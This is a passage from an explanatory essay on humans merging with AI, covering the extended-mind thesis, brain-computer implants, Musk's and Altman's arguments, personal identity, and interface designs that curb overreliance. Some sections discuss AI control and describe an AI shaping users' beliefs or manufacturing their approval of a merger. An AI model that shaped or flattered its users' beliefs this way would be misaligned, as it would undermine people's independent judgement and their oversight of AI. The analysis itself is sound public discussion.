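| Replacement of brain tissue | Artificial parts and the remaining brain | The brain's own speed | Probably impossible | Hypothetical |

### Partners with different jobs

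The psychologist and computer pioneer J. C. R. Licklider (1960) borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. A fig tree needs a particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree. Licklider hoped people and computers would come to depend on each other in a similar way.

Licklider tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time preparing to think. For instance, he spent hours plotting graphs, then saw what they meant as soon as he had finished. He wanted computers to take over such work and to answer quickly enough for a person to think with them, as one does with a colleague. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations for which the computer had no routine.

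Licklider did not count every combination of person and machine as symbiosis. He called some largely automatic systems of his day "semi-automatic" because their human operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. A chatbot user can end up in a similar position. The students who had Claude do their creating and analysing gave it the work that Licklider had reserved for people.

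He expected that the person's and the computer's contributions would often blend so completely that they would be hard to tell apart, for example when the computer suggested what the person was already inclined to do. He also thought the partnership would probably be temporary, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things. He guessed that it might last 15 years, but added that it could be 10 or 500.

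### A notebook as part of a mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that some thinking takes place outside the head. Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape mentally, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose and press a button that rotates it on the screen. They often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. If a brain implant rotated the shape, we would call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head.

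They then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, which he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to the museum too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the notebook does the same job for him. They name three features that make this plausible:

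- Otto relies on the notebook constantly, and rarely acts without it when it is relevant.
- The information is directly available without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.

A fourth feature is that Otto consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that belief requires this, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

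In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail these conditions for most people. A chatbot on a phone comes closer to meeting them. It is nearly always available, and many users readily endorse its answers, even wrong ones, as Shaw and Nave found. But it fails the fourth condition because it writes sentences its user has never seen. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coined the word "midtended" for such cases, which fall between what a person intends and what an outside aid adds. Clark's 2025 article *Extending Minds with Generative AI* applies his thesis to generative AI, which it treats as a continuation of the hybrid thinking systems people have long built.

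Automatic endorsement is a problem for anyone worried about AI controlling how people understand the world, because a chatbot becomes a better candidate for being part of someone's mind the less they question it. Otto has little reason to question his notebook, since he wrote it himself and a stranger would have to get hold of it to change an entry. But a company can change a chatbot's answers for everyone overnight. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with, though he would walk to the wrong street either way.

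### One unit that regulates itself

*Position: AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) goes further than the notebook argument. It objects that AI safety researchers usually treat AI as an outside agent that people must constrain, even though AI now influences what people notice, which options they compare and how they reason. Gutoreva and colleagues propose treating the person and the AI as a single cognitive unit, designed so that each keeps the other in check, which they call co-regulation. Their division of labour resembles Licklider's, with people responsible for goals, values and context, and AI for finding patterns and exploring alternatives.

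Gutoreva and colleagues' best point is that AI can influence people before they start thinking. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Gutoreva and colleagues borrow the term "System 0" for AI that acts before either, such as a recommendation system that chooses which articles someone will see. Readers can doubt the articles they see, but if they never learn what was left out, nothing prompts them to doubt the selection. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that System 0 still lacks direct empirical support.

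They also say that nobody has directly tested their framework and that its main concepts are hard to measure. They suggest measuring how closely a person's decisions track the AI's over time, or how often the person's conclusions depart from its suggestions. Neither measure would show whether the unit was working well, because someone who agrees with an AI 95% of the time may have checked every answer or none.

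One objection they consider is that humans and AI adapt too differently to coordinate properly. They reply that people with unequal roles coordinate all the time. That is true, but colleagues can usually complain to each other and be heard, whereas a user can't retrain a commercial model. So it may mostly be the AI that regulates the user. And if the user has lost the skills needed to question the AI, calling the pair one unit doesn't restore them, so the pair would still need an independent outside check.

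### What brain implants can do

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. The best-known maker is Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which put its first implant in a person in January 2024. It had 21 participants by late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). On 25 November, the company reported more than 30 participants and announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test of safety and effectiveness. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s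 Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) stresses that the FDA has not approved the implant itself.

A robot inserts the thin, electrode-carrying threads of Neuralink's implant into a part of the brain that controls movement. Participants try to move a hand, and software learns to turn the resulting signals into cursor movements. After a few minutes they no longer think about the hand. Neuralink says that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, and that several participants have matched this. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) It also says that participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Some of the first patient's threads retracted, which led the company to make changes, and it reports no serious harm from the device.

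University researchers have produced comparable results. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that let one participant type 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. That participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. The other, who had ALS and could not speak, typed more slowly, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Other groups decode attempted speech. In 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with roughly a quarter of words wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, decoded the speech of a man with ALS more slowly, but with only about 3% of words wrong.

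These are real medical achievements for people who had lost the ability to type or speak, but they show much less about merging minds. Surgeons gave Neuralink's first patient a set of brain electrodes that read movement signals, and the software that interprets those signals runs outside his brain. Yet in *The Merge*, a magazine article about him, Vance writes that the patient would have AI "fused right into his brain".

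In October 2026 Neuralink engineers let a participant start an AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. The agent, based on Grok, carried out the task on a computer, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that this was a prototype with one participant and that the company has published no figures on its accuracy. Even if the prototype works well, Grok receives a command much as it would from a keyboard, so this is still Licklider's partnership between human and computer, with a new input device.

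The boundary between person and AI is less clear in the decoding. Brown's system passes the letters it detects through a language model, which predicts what the person meant. At a 1.6% error rate, this mostly helps. But a model that made predictions from less evidence could finish a sentence with a thought the person didn't have, as the biased writing assistants did, and someone who can't speak may find it tiring to object. OpenAI has described the task as reconstructing what a person intends without inventing it, according to Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026).

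Other companies want to avoid opening the skull. Synchron places its device in a blood vessel near the brain, and its early trials in Australia and the United States involved ten people. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded and OpenAI helped to fund, emerged in January 2026 with $252 million and a plan to use molecules and ultrasound. Observer reports that the company thinks of the project "in decades rather than years". According to Infobae, it would infer brain activity from changes in blood flow. Because blood flow takes a second or more to respond, that signal alone seems unlikely to be faster than a keyboard.

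### Reading is ahead of writing

The speeds above all describe information leaving the brain. Existing devices that send signals to the brain do simpler things. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve, deep brain stimulation reduces the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and researchers have produced sensations of touch and spots of light by stimulating the brain's surface layers. Neuralink's Blindsight, which aims to restore some sight, was still waiting for regulatory approval in January 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

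None of these devices conveys a fact or an argument. A person could perhaps read an AI's answer as spots of light, but would still have to understand it in the ordinary way. Downloading knowledge into a brain would require knowing how that particular brain stores, say, the causes of a war, which scientists don't know.

### Would a faster link help?

Musk has long argued that people communicate with computers too slowly to keep up with AI. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech think a telephone would serve him about as well as an implant, because the limit is in the person rather than the link. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion. A very fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character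 carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in video games and memory contests.

The same conversion, at five characters to a word, puts the implants on one scale but ignores errors. The figure of 140 words a minute is the conversational speed Neuralink hopes to reach in its speech trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

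| Way of producing text | Words per minute | Bits per second, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Brown University's typing implant | 22 | 2 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 | 3 |
| Stanford's speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5 |
| Very fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal | 140 | 12 |

(Neuralink's higher cursor scores are a different measure, since they treat every target on the screen as equally likely.)

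Going from 2 bits per second to 10 would be an enormous gain for someone who can't move or speak, but most other people's hands and voices already work at about 10 bits per second. The AI that out-argued elite debaters wrote 294 words in under a second, which would take a person about two and a half minutes at that rate. An implant that only speeds up typing doesn't close that gap.

Higher figures for devices don't refute the estimate. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims over 200 bits per second for its Connexus implant, but that measures how fast the device can collect information, not how fast a person can decide what to say.

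The better objection is that Zheng and Meister count mainly what people deliberately do. The brain handles far more information when it keeps someone upright on a moving bus, and an implant might pick up signals that never lead to a choice, such as surprise or a half-formed idea. It could send an AI much more than 10 bits per second, but the person would not have decided to share most of that information, which is one reason for rules on neural data. Researchers have decoded some words that people only said in their heads, and in 2025 a Stanford-led team tested a system that ignored inner speech until the user thought of a password.

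Bandwidth also matters less to merging than Musk suggests. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory connects only slowly to the rest of her brain. They say she still believes what she remembers, as long as she can get at it without a struggle. If they are right, someone typing to a chatbot could come close to merging with it by always consulting it and never doubting its answers.

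### Replacing the brain piece by piece

The most complete merger exists only in thought experiments. Philosophers have imagined surgeons replacing brain cells one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. Chalmers argued in the 1990s that the person would probably stay conscious throughout, because otherwise their experience would fade while they sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. John Searle took the possibility of such fading seriously.

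A person whose new parts did only what the old ones did would have an artificial brain but would not have merged with an AI. A merger would require parts that do something new, like the extra short-term memory that Clark and Chalmers imagine people plugging in. The person could unplug such a module but could not get back brain tissue that surgeons had removed. They would also have to judge the new parts with a brain that already included some of them, so they might not notice if a part made wrong conclusions feel right.

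## How should a merger be judged?

The best-known advocates of merging are Elon Musk of Neuralink and Sam Altman of Merge Labs. They expect AI to become far more intelligent than people and see merging as a way for people to keep some say in what happens next.

### The case for merging

In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk pointed out that gorillas and chimpanzees now live in small corners of the world because humans became much smarter. He wanted Neuralink to achieve a "symbiosis" with AI so that humans would avoid the same fate and governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on intelligence. He guessed that the symbiosis would take about a decade to achieve. Teslarati quotes him as saying that a fast link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem", the problem of keeping powerful AI doing what people want.

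Musk argues that people communicate too slowly. Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, an unofficial collection of his statements, quotes his 2024 estimate that a person puts out less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He thinks faster communication between people and AI would help keep AI aligned with what humanity wants, though Musk Wiki adds that he doesn't present this as a complete solution.

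Musk's figure of one bit per second comes to 86,400 bits a day. At roughly five bits per word, that is around 17,000 words, about what an ordinary person says in a day. The figure is low mainly because people spend most of the day asleep, silent or listening. A faster link wouldn't give them more to say or give an AI any reason to obey them.

Musk's own standard of success may have dropped. He used to warn that humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, hands over to the main system and then has nothing left to do, so this role falls far short of keeping pace with AI. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he described this outcome as a possible success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though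 he still warned about AI's risks.

In *The Merge*, Altman (2017) is more concerned with conflict. He argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, so it would be better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He considers a merge "probably our best-case scenario". It could involve electrodes in the brain, or everyone could just become very close friends with a chatbot.

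Merging would prevent this conflict only if every powerful AI joined the team. Any unmerged AI systems would remain, and people who had merged with rival systems could still fight each other. Altman cites phones and search engines as the start of the merge, which is also awkward for his case because he describes them as controlling people and finds their algorithms very hard to resist. He must therefore want a different kind of merge, but he says only that we have to work out what a successful one looks like.

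The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* comes closest to the worry that AI could control how people understand the world. It argues that people will struggle to keep their "collective grasp on the world" without further breakthroughs, including a faster fusion of man and machine.

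A more ambitious argument starts from biology. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and today neither the mitochondria nor the cells can live without the other. On this view, humans and AI should form a joint organism in the same way, because the four alternatives either can't last or leave people with no secure place:

- AI as an enemy. One side wins, or both exhaust themselves.
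- AI as an obedient tool. Organisations that let their AI set goals and make plans outcompete those that don't, so obedience erodes.
- AI as a confined adviser. Strict confinement makes it nearly useless, and under loose confinement people carry out its advice anyway.
- AI as a ruler. This could last, but people would have no bargaining power, and the ruler might eventually do without them.

The argument's weak point is that competition would also erode the partnership, since a firm whose AI never waited for its human partner would beat one whose AI did. Supporters want to prevent this by making humans and AI depend on each other, for instance by requiring several human-supervised systems with different software to approve any large payment or weapons launch. That rule seems sensible, but it would also help to keep AI an obedient tool, and it doesn't require anyone to merge with AI.

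Mitochondria are also a discouraging precedent. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, and the genes for nearly all of the thousand or so proteins that mitochondria use are in the cell's nucleus. Mitochondria survived, but they lost almost all control over what they are made of. Some partners have lasted tens of millions of years without fusing, including the fig trees and pollinating insects that Licklider used as an example.

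### Would the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person would always survive merging with AI. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she points out that we don't know whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with microchips would end the person's experiences, the possibility that Searle took seriously. Even if they can, the merger might change the person so much that the result would be someone else.

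How much change is too much depends on what a person is. Schneider describes three theories:

- Psychological continuity. A person is an overall pattern of memories and mental abilities, and could survive in silicon if the pattern did.
- Brain-based materialism. A person is their body and brain, and could not survive the replacement of either.
- The no-self view. There is no underlying self, so nobody is there to survive or die. Someone who believes this might still merge because they want more intelligence in the universe.

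Kurzweil favours a version of the first theory and compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks. Schneider replies with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up healthy, but he climbs out of the scanner still ill while the android begins his new life. Both have Jake's pattern, but they can't both be Jake. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern isn't enough to be the same person, and that a person must probably also follow a continuous path through space and time. If so, uploading a mind to a computer would create a replacement, and the original person would still die.

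This is a strong argument against copying, but it doesn't apply to gradual replacement, which creates no second Jake and leaves the patient on a single continuous path. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) imagines someone who adds a chip for working memory, then one for the internet, then others. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?" There may be no exact point, just as there is no exact day on which a child becomes an adult. If so, a customer who wants to stop just before losing their identity has no clear place to stop.

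Schneider has also used a Greg Egan story in which a chip called "the jewel", implanted at birth, learns to imitate its owner's brain. She doubts that the jewel could ever truly be the person, according to *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be "Suicide for the mind"*. Because the jewel and the brain exist side by side, this example is closer to copying a brain than to replacing its cells one at a time. Futurism reports her warning that Musk's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind". Her warning may be fair for replacing a whole brain, but it is far too strong for an implant that moves a cursor.

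In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that declining to upload yourself is the rational bet. He reasons that people who upload gain something if machines can be conscious but die if machines can't, while those who decline can still benefit from better medicine. Uploading looks like a much better bet for Jake, who is about to die anyway, than for a healthy 30-year-old.

Agar's other objection applies even if the person survives. He opposes radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond what humans can do today, because it could cut people off from what they value as humans. A runner who could finish a marathon in ten minutes might no longer see the point of running one. Agar accepts more moderate enhancement, so his objection doesn't rule out many implants.

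### Reliance on a "foreign" intelligence

*Genesis* (2024), by Kissinger, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, is more concerned with what merging would do to the species. The Washington Times (2024), which obtained an advance copy, reports that the book considers a society that creates a hereditary line of people designed to work with AI. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie call this undesirable. They fear that humanity could split into several lines, "some infinitely more powerful than others", and that people whose mental powers came from AI could become biologically and psychologically reliant on "foreign" intelligence.

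This warning mainly concerns genetic redesign, which people would pass on to their descendants, unlike an implant. On one reviewer's reading, *Genesis* is cautiously hopeful about brain-computer interfaces, and so does not reject every kind of merger. But parents could also choose implants for their children. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until something like Neuralink can augment the children's intelligence. Someone who received an implant as a baby would never have known their own judgement without it.

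Kissinger and his co-authors would rather make machines more like humans than humans more like machines. They recognise that this raises the question of which humans machines should resemble, and suggest that machines learn different moral, legal and religious rules in each country. That could preserve some variety among AI systems, but if a government chose the rules for its country, everyone there might still depend on a single approved view.

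### Seven questions

A single verdict on merging isn't very useful, because different objections apply to different kinds of merger. The table compares three cases on seven questions: someone who consults a chatbot on everything, someone with an implant linked to an AI, and someone whose brain is gradually replaced with artificial parts that include an AI. Only the first case is common today.

| Question | Chatbot user | Implant user | Gradually replaced brain |
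|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person survive? | Yes | Yes, on most theories, while the brain stays largely intact | Disputed |
| Which part does the thinking? | Depends on the user's habits | The brain, with today's devices. Unclear if a device could put ideas into the brain | Increasingly the artificial parts |
| Can the human part detect and reject the AI's errors? | Yes, with other sources and the skill to use them | The same, as long as the AI's output appears on a screen. Much harder if it arrives as a feeling or memory | Less and less, as the human part shrinks |
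| Can the person undo it? | Yes, though lost skills may take time to return | By switching it off or having surgery | Probably not |
| Who controls updates? | The AI company | The makers of the implant and the AI, sometimes the same people | Whoever makes the parts |
| Who is left out? | People without internet access, and those who refuse | Nearly everyone today. Later, those who can't afford it or don't want surgery | Probably nearly everyone at first |
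| Does the human part still contribute? | On some tasks | On the same tasks, with a faster link | Eventually there may be no human part |

The chatbot user does best on survival and on undoing the merger, but can still do badly on thinking and on detecting errors. An implant isn't automatically worse, because someone who uses one to type their own sentences keeps more control of their beliefs than someone who accepts every answer from a chatbot on their phone.

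The ability to undo a merger is more complicated than the table shows. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she felt she had become one with it. When the company that made it ran out of money, doctors removed it, although she had tried to buy it. A fair test of a merger should therefore check whether the person can end it and whether anyone else can end it against their will.

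Replacing an implant's hardware means more surgery. Vance notes that Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, was by definition getting the worst implant the company would ever make. Software is easier to change, which helps a company fix faults but also lets it alter what the user receives. Schneider thinks individuals and their cultures should decide "the shape of the mind", not AI companies.

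So far, companies are well placed to decide. OpenAI funds Merge Labs and is collaborating with it on scientific models and research tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. Padmanabhan (2026), in *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs*, places the deal in an "increasingly circular web" around OpenAI. Musk controls both Neuralink and the maker of Grok. These interests are hard to reconcile with Musk's hope of keeping intelligence out of the hands of large corporations, though they don't make the companies' arguments wrong. If the same person controls the implant and the AI, a customer may have nobody else to turn to.

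In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) predicts that the technology elite will merge with AI and leave everyone else behind. That is possible, but Torres offers little evidence beyond the habits of billionaires, and mobile phones were also a luxury for the rich before they spread to everyone else. Torres also claims that, by Altman's account, people will be enslaved and then eliminated, which goes well beyond anything in Altman's essay. Torres makes a better point by quoting Kurzweil's claim that those who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If people who refuse to merge can't find work or take part in politics, merging is hardly a free choice.

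People who refuse to merge also matter to those who merge, because they can check merged people's beliefs without relying on the same AI. But if merged people become far more capable, unmerged people may no longer understand their arguments, and would have the same difficulty that mathematicians have with proofs nobody can read.

### Does merging prevent outside control?

Suppose two pharmacists in the imaginary town each have an advanced implant linked to the town's model, which wrongly treats a dangerous drug combination as safe. When the first pharmacist has doubts, her implant shows her the original drug trials. She reads them, notices that they excluded older patients, and rejects the model's advice. The implant made her harder to mislead because it helped her use her own judgement.

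The second pharmacist's implant gives him the conclusion directly. He feels sure that the combination is safe, the way he feels sure of his own name. The error never reaches him as a claim he could question, so he doesn't reject it. If the company changes the model overnight, he wakes up with a different belief and may think he has always held it.

Merging protected the first pharmacist from outside control but put the second fully under it. A persuasive chatbot has to produce arguments, and a user can stop reading or ask someone else. If an AI forms a person's beliefs itself, whoever controls the AI no longer needs to persuade anyone. The maker's good intentions wouldn't be enough protection, since a hacker or a government might gain access to the system.

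The advocates' central claim is therefore true only if the human part can reject what the AI offers and has some independent way to tell when it should. Both conditions also matter for people who use AI on a screen. Merging provides neither, and the closest forms of merger make both harder to keep.

As with chatbots, it would also matter whether everyone used the same AI. If everyone in a town merged with one model, they could no longer get a second opinion from each other, even though they would all feel better informed.

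### Does the human part still contribute?

Even a merger that kept human judgement in charge would face pressure from rivals who had dropped human judgement. The strength of that pressure depends on whether a human and an AI together do better than the AI alone.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone, but worse than either humans or AI alone, whichever was better. The teams tended to fall short of that better performer on tasks that required a decision, and did relatively well when creating content.

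The results also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. People knew when to overrule the AI about birds, but didn't know enough to do so about reviews.

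Most of the AI systems in those experiments are now badly out of date, so the averages are a poor guide to current AI. The pattern is less encouraging for human contributors than the averages are. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the fake reviews, unless people also improve or learn when to defer.

A newer trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), tested a better-designed partnership. Seventy US doctors diagnosed written cases. A specially instructed version of GPT-4 gave its opinion either before or after the doctor, then compared the two opinions and criticised both. Doctors with only conventional resources scored 75%, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it.

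So the AI clearly helped the doctors. When they answered first, seeing the AI's opinion improved their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. But the trial found no evidence that the doctors helped the AI. It was too small to rule out a modest effect, good or bad, and written cases leave out much of what doctors do, such as noticing that a patient is hiding something.

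The AI may also have been influenced by the doctors. 

In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues made this comparison after the trial, and the doctors who went second may have deliberately added new ideas. Still, it suggests that when a human and an AI work closely together, either can lose its independence from the other. A doctor would then mistake the AI's repetition of the doctor's own ideas for a second opinion.

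Chess players have been through a similar change. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers. For some years a skilled human could improve on a chess program's play, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, if anything. Licklider expected the human contribution to shrink in much the same way in the partnership he proposed between people and computers.

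A faster link between the human and the AI wouldn't solve this. Suppose an AI makes a decision in one second and its human partner takes 60 seconds to check it, 30 for reading and replying and 30 for thinking. A perfect brain implant could eliminate the reading and replying, but the pair would still take 31 seconds, while a rival AI without a human partner would take one. To speed up the pair further, the human would have to let the AI do the thinking too, and would then no longer be checking its decisions.

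People might still contribute something other than accuracy. An AI may know better than residents which road layout would reduce accidents, but the residents have to decide whether a quieter high street is worth a longer drive. A law can also require human approval, and some customers will pay for it. These reasons for keeping people involved hold even if the AI is better than they are, but only if people can tell whether the result is what they wanted.

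### Can merged people judge their own merger?

Asking people who have merged with AI whether it is good may not help someone else decide whether to do it. The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why in *Transformative Experience* (2014), using the example of an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they tell you that their new life is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try. You can't know beforehand what it is like, and the change would also alter what you care about, so it is unclear whether you should judge it by the values you have now or by the ones you would have afterwards.

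Paul's problem would arise even if the vampires were honest and right about their own lives. But their preferences may also have adapted to those lives, which is a reason to doubt their judgement. Jon Elster, a social theorist, illustrated this kind of adaptation with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People often come to want only what their situation allows, so their contentment may just show that they have adjusted. Someone who could no longer think well without an AI might sincerely say that they had never enjoyed thinking alone.

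An AI that merged with a person might also directly produce that person's approval of the merger. Agar compares radical enhancement to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which aliens replace people with duplicates who consider the change an improvement. A milder version already exists, since people rated flattering advice highly even when it made them less willing to repair a conflict.

To see how much this weakens their testimony, suppose a new kind of merger is as likely to be bad for people as good. If 95% of people would approve after a good merger and 30% after a bad one, hearing one person approve raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 76%. But if the AI makes 90% of people approve even of a bad merger, one approval raises the chance only to 51%. A complaint would then be stronger evidence, because it would lower the chance from 50% to 33%. Approval from a thousand people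 wouldn't add much if the same AI had shaped all their opinions.

Education also changes the people who judge it. Someone who has learned to read is usually glad of it, though they couldn't have known beforehand what they were missing. We still trust literate people to judge literacy, and an advocate of merging could argue that we should therefore trust merged people to judge the merger.

The comparison with schooling is fair and shows that approval after a deep change isn't worthless. But good schooling usually gives people the means to criticise it, and plenty of graduates complain about their schools. They also learned from many teachers and books, and no teacher can revise their beliefs overnight. When schooling lacks these features, we call it indoctrination, and we don't take its graduates' enthusiasm as proof that it was good for them. A merged person's approval deserves more weight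 if they could have come to disapprove and could have said so.

Researchers could also test merged people on questions with known answers and compare them with similar people who had not merged. They could ask what would change the merged people's minds. If the link were reversible, the best check would be to switch it off until its effects wore off, and then ask again.

Doctors in the Netherlands once did something like this. Deep brain stimulation helped a man with severe Parkinson's disease move much better, but it also made him manic, and medication couldn't control the mania. Without it he was bedridden but thought clearly. His doctors switched it off and asked him which life he preferred. He chose the stimulation, even though it meant living in a psychiatric hospital. His choice carries more weight because he made it without the device's influence, and nobody could offer the same test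 to someone whose brain had already been replaced.

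## Which designs keep human judgement at work?

For now, most people will use AI on a screen, and the screen's design can make errors easier or harder to catch. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the goal as appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it helps and rejecting it when it doesn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that show people how reliable the AI is. Either kind can fail by making people more suspicious or more trusting of all advice, whether it is good or bad.

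### A traffic light for doctors

In their first trial, Qazi and colleagues showed that planted errors mislead even doctors trained to use AI. They later tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

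Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings to set the light. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise.

Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the true benefit could be very small. Planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by 14.0 points in the first trial, so the cues may have recovered about half of that loss, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The overall score covers both sound and flawed recommendations, so it could have risen because red lights alerted doctors to bad advice or because the other lights reassured them about good advice. The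 trial included more than the 50 doctors planned in its registration, which is a strength as long as the researchers didn't add people after looking at the results.

The light's task was probably easier in the trial than it would be in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, so the three models were judging mistakes they might never have made themselves. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 is likely to approve it, and the other two models may make the same mistake.

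A warning light that misses too many of an AI's errors can be worse than no light. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and doctors without a light catch 30 of the errors. With a light, they recheck every red case, catch all the errors there, and trust the AI's advice in the rest. If the light turns red for 80 of the errors, the doctors catch 80. But if the models share most of their mistakes and the light turns red for only 20, the doctors catch 20, which is 10 fewer than without it.

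In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) call this "misinformed deference". The user is already paying attention, but to a misleading sign of reliability, so a prompt to look at it more carefully may reinforce the mistake. They recommend basing warnings on evidence such as whether the sources an AI retrieved agree. They distrust an AI's stated confidence, which is often high whether or not the answer is right. Averaging the stated confidence of three models, as the trial did, helps only to the extent that the models are overconfident about different things.

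### Answering before the AI does

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs:

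- They answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a delay or a button. The table combines all three designs.

| | No AI | AI, shown immediately | AI, with a forcing design |
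|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap overall, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

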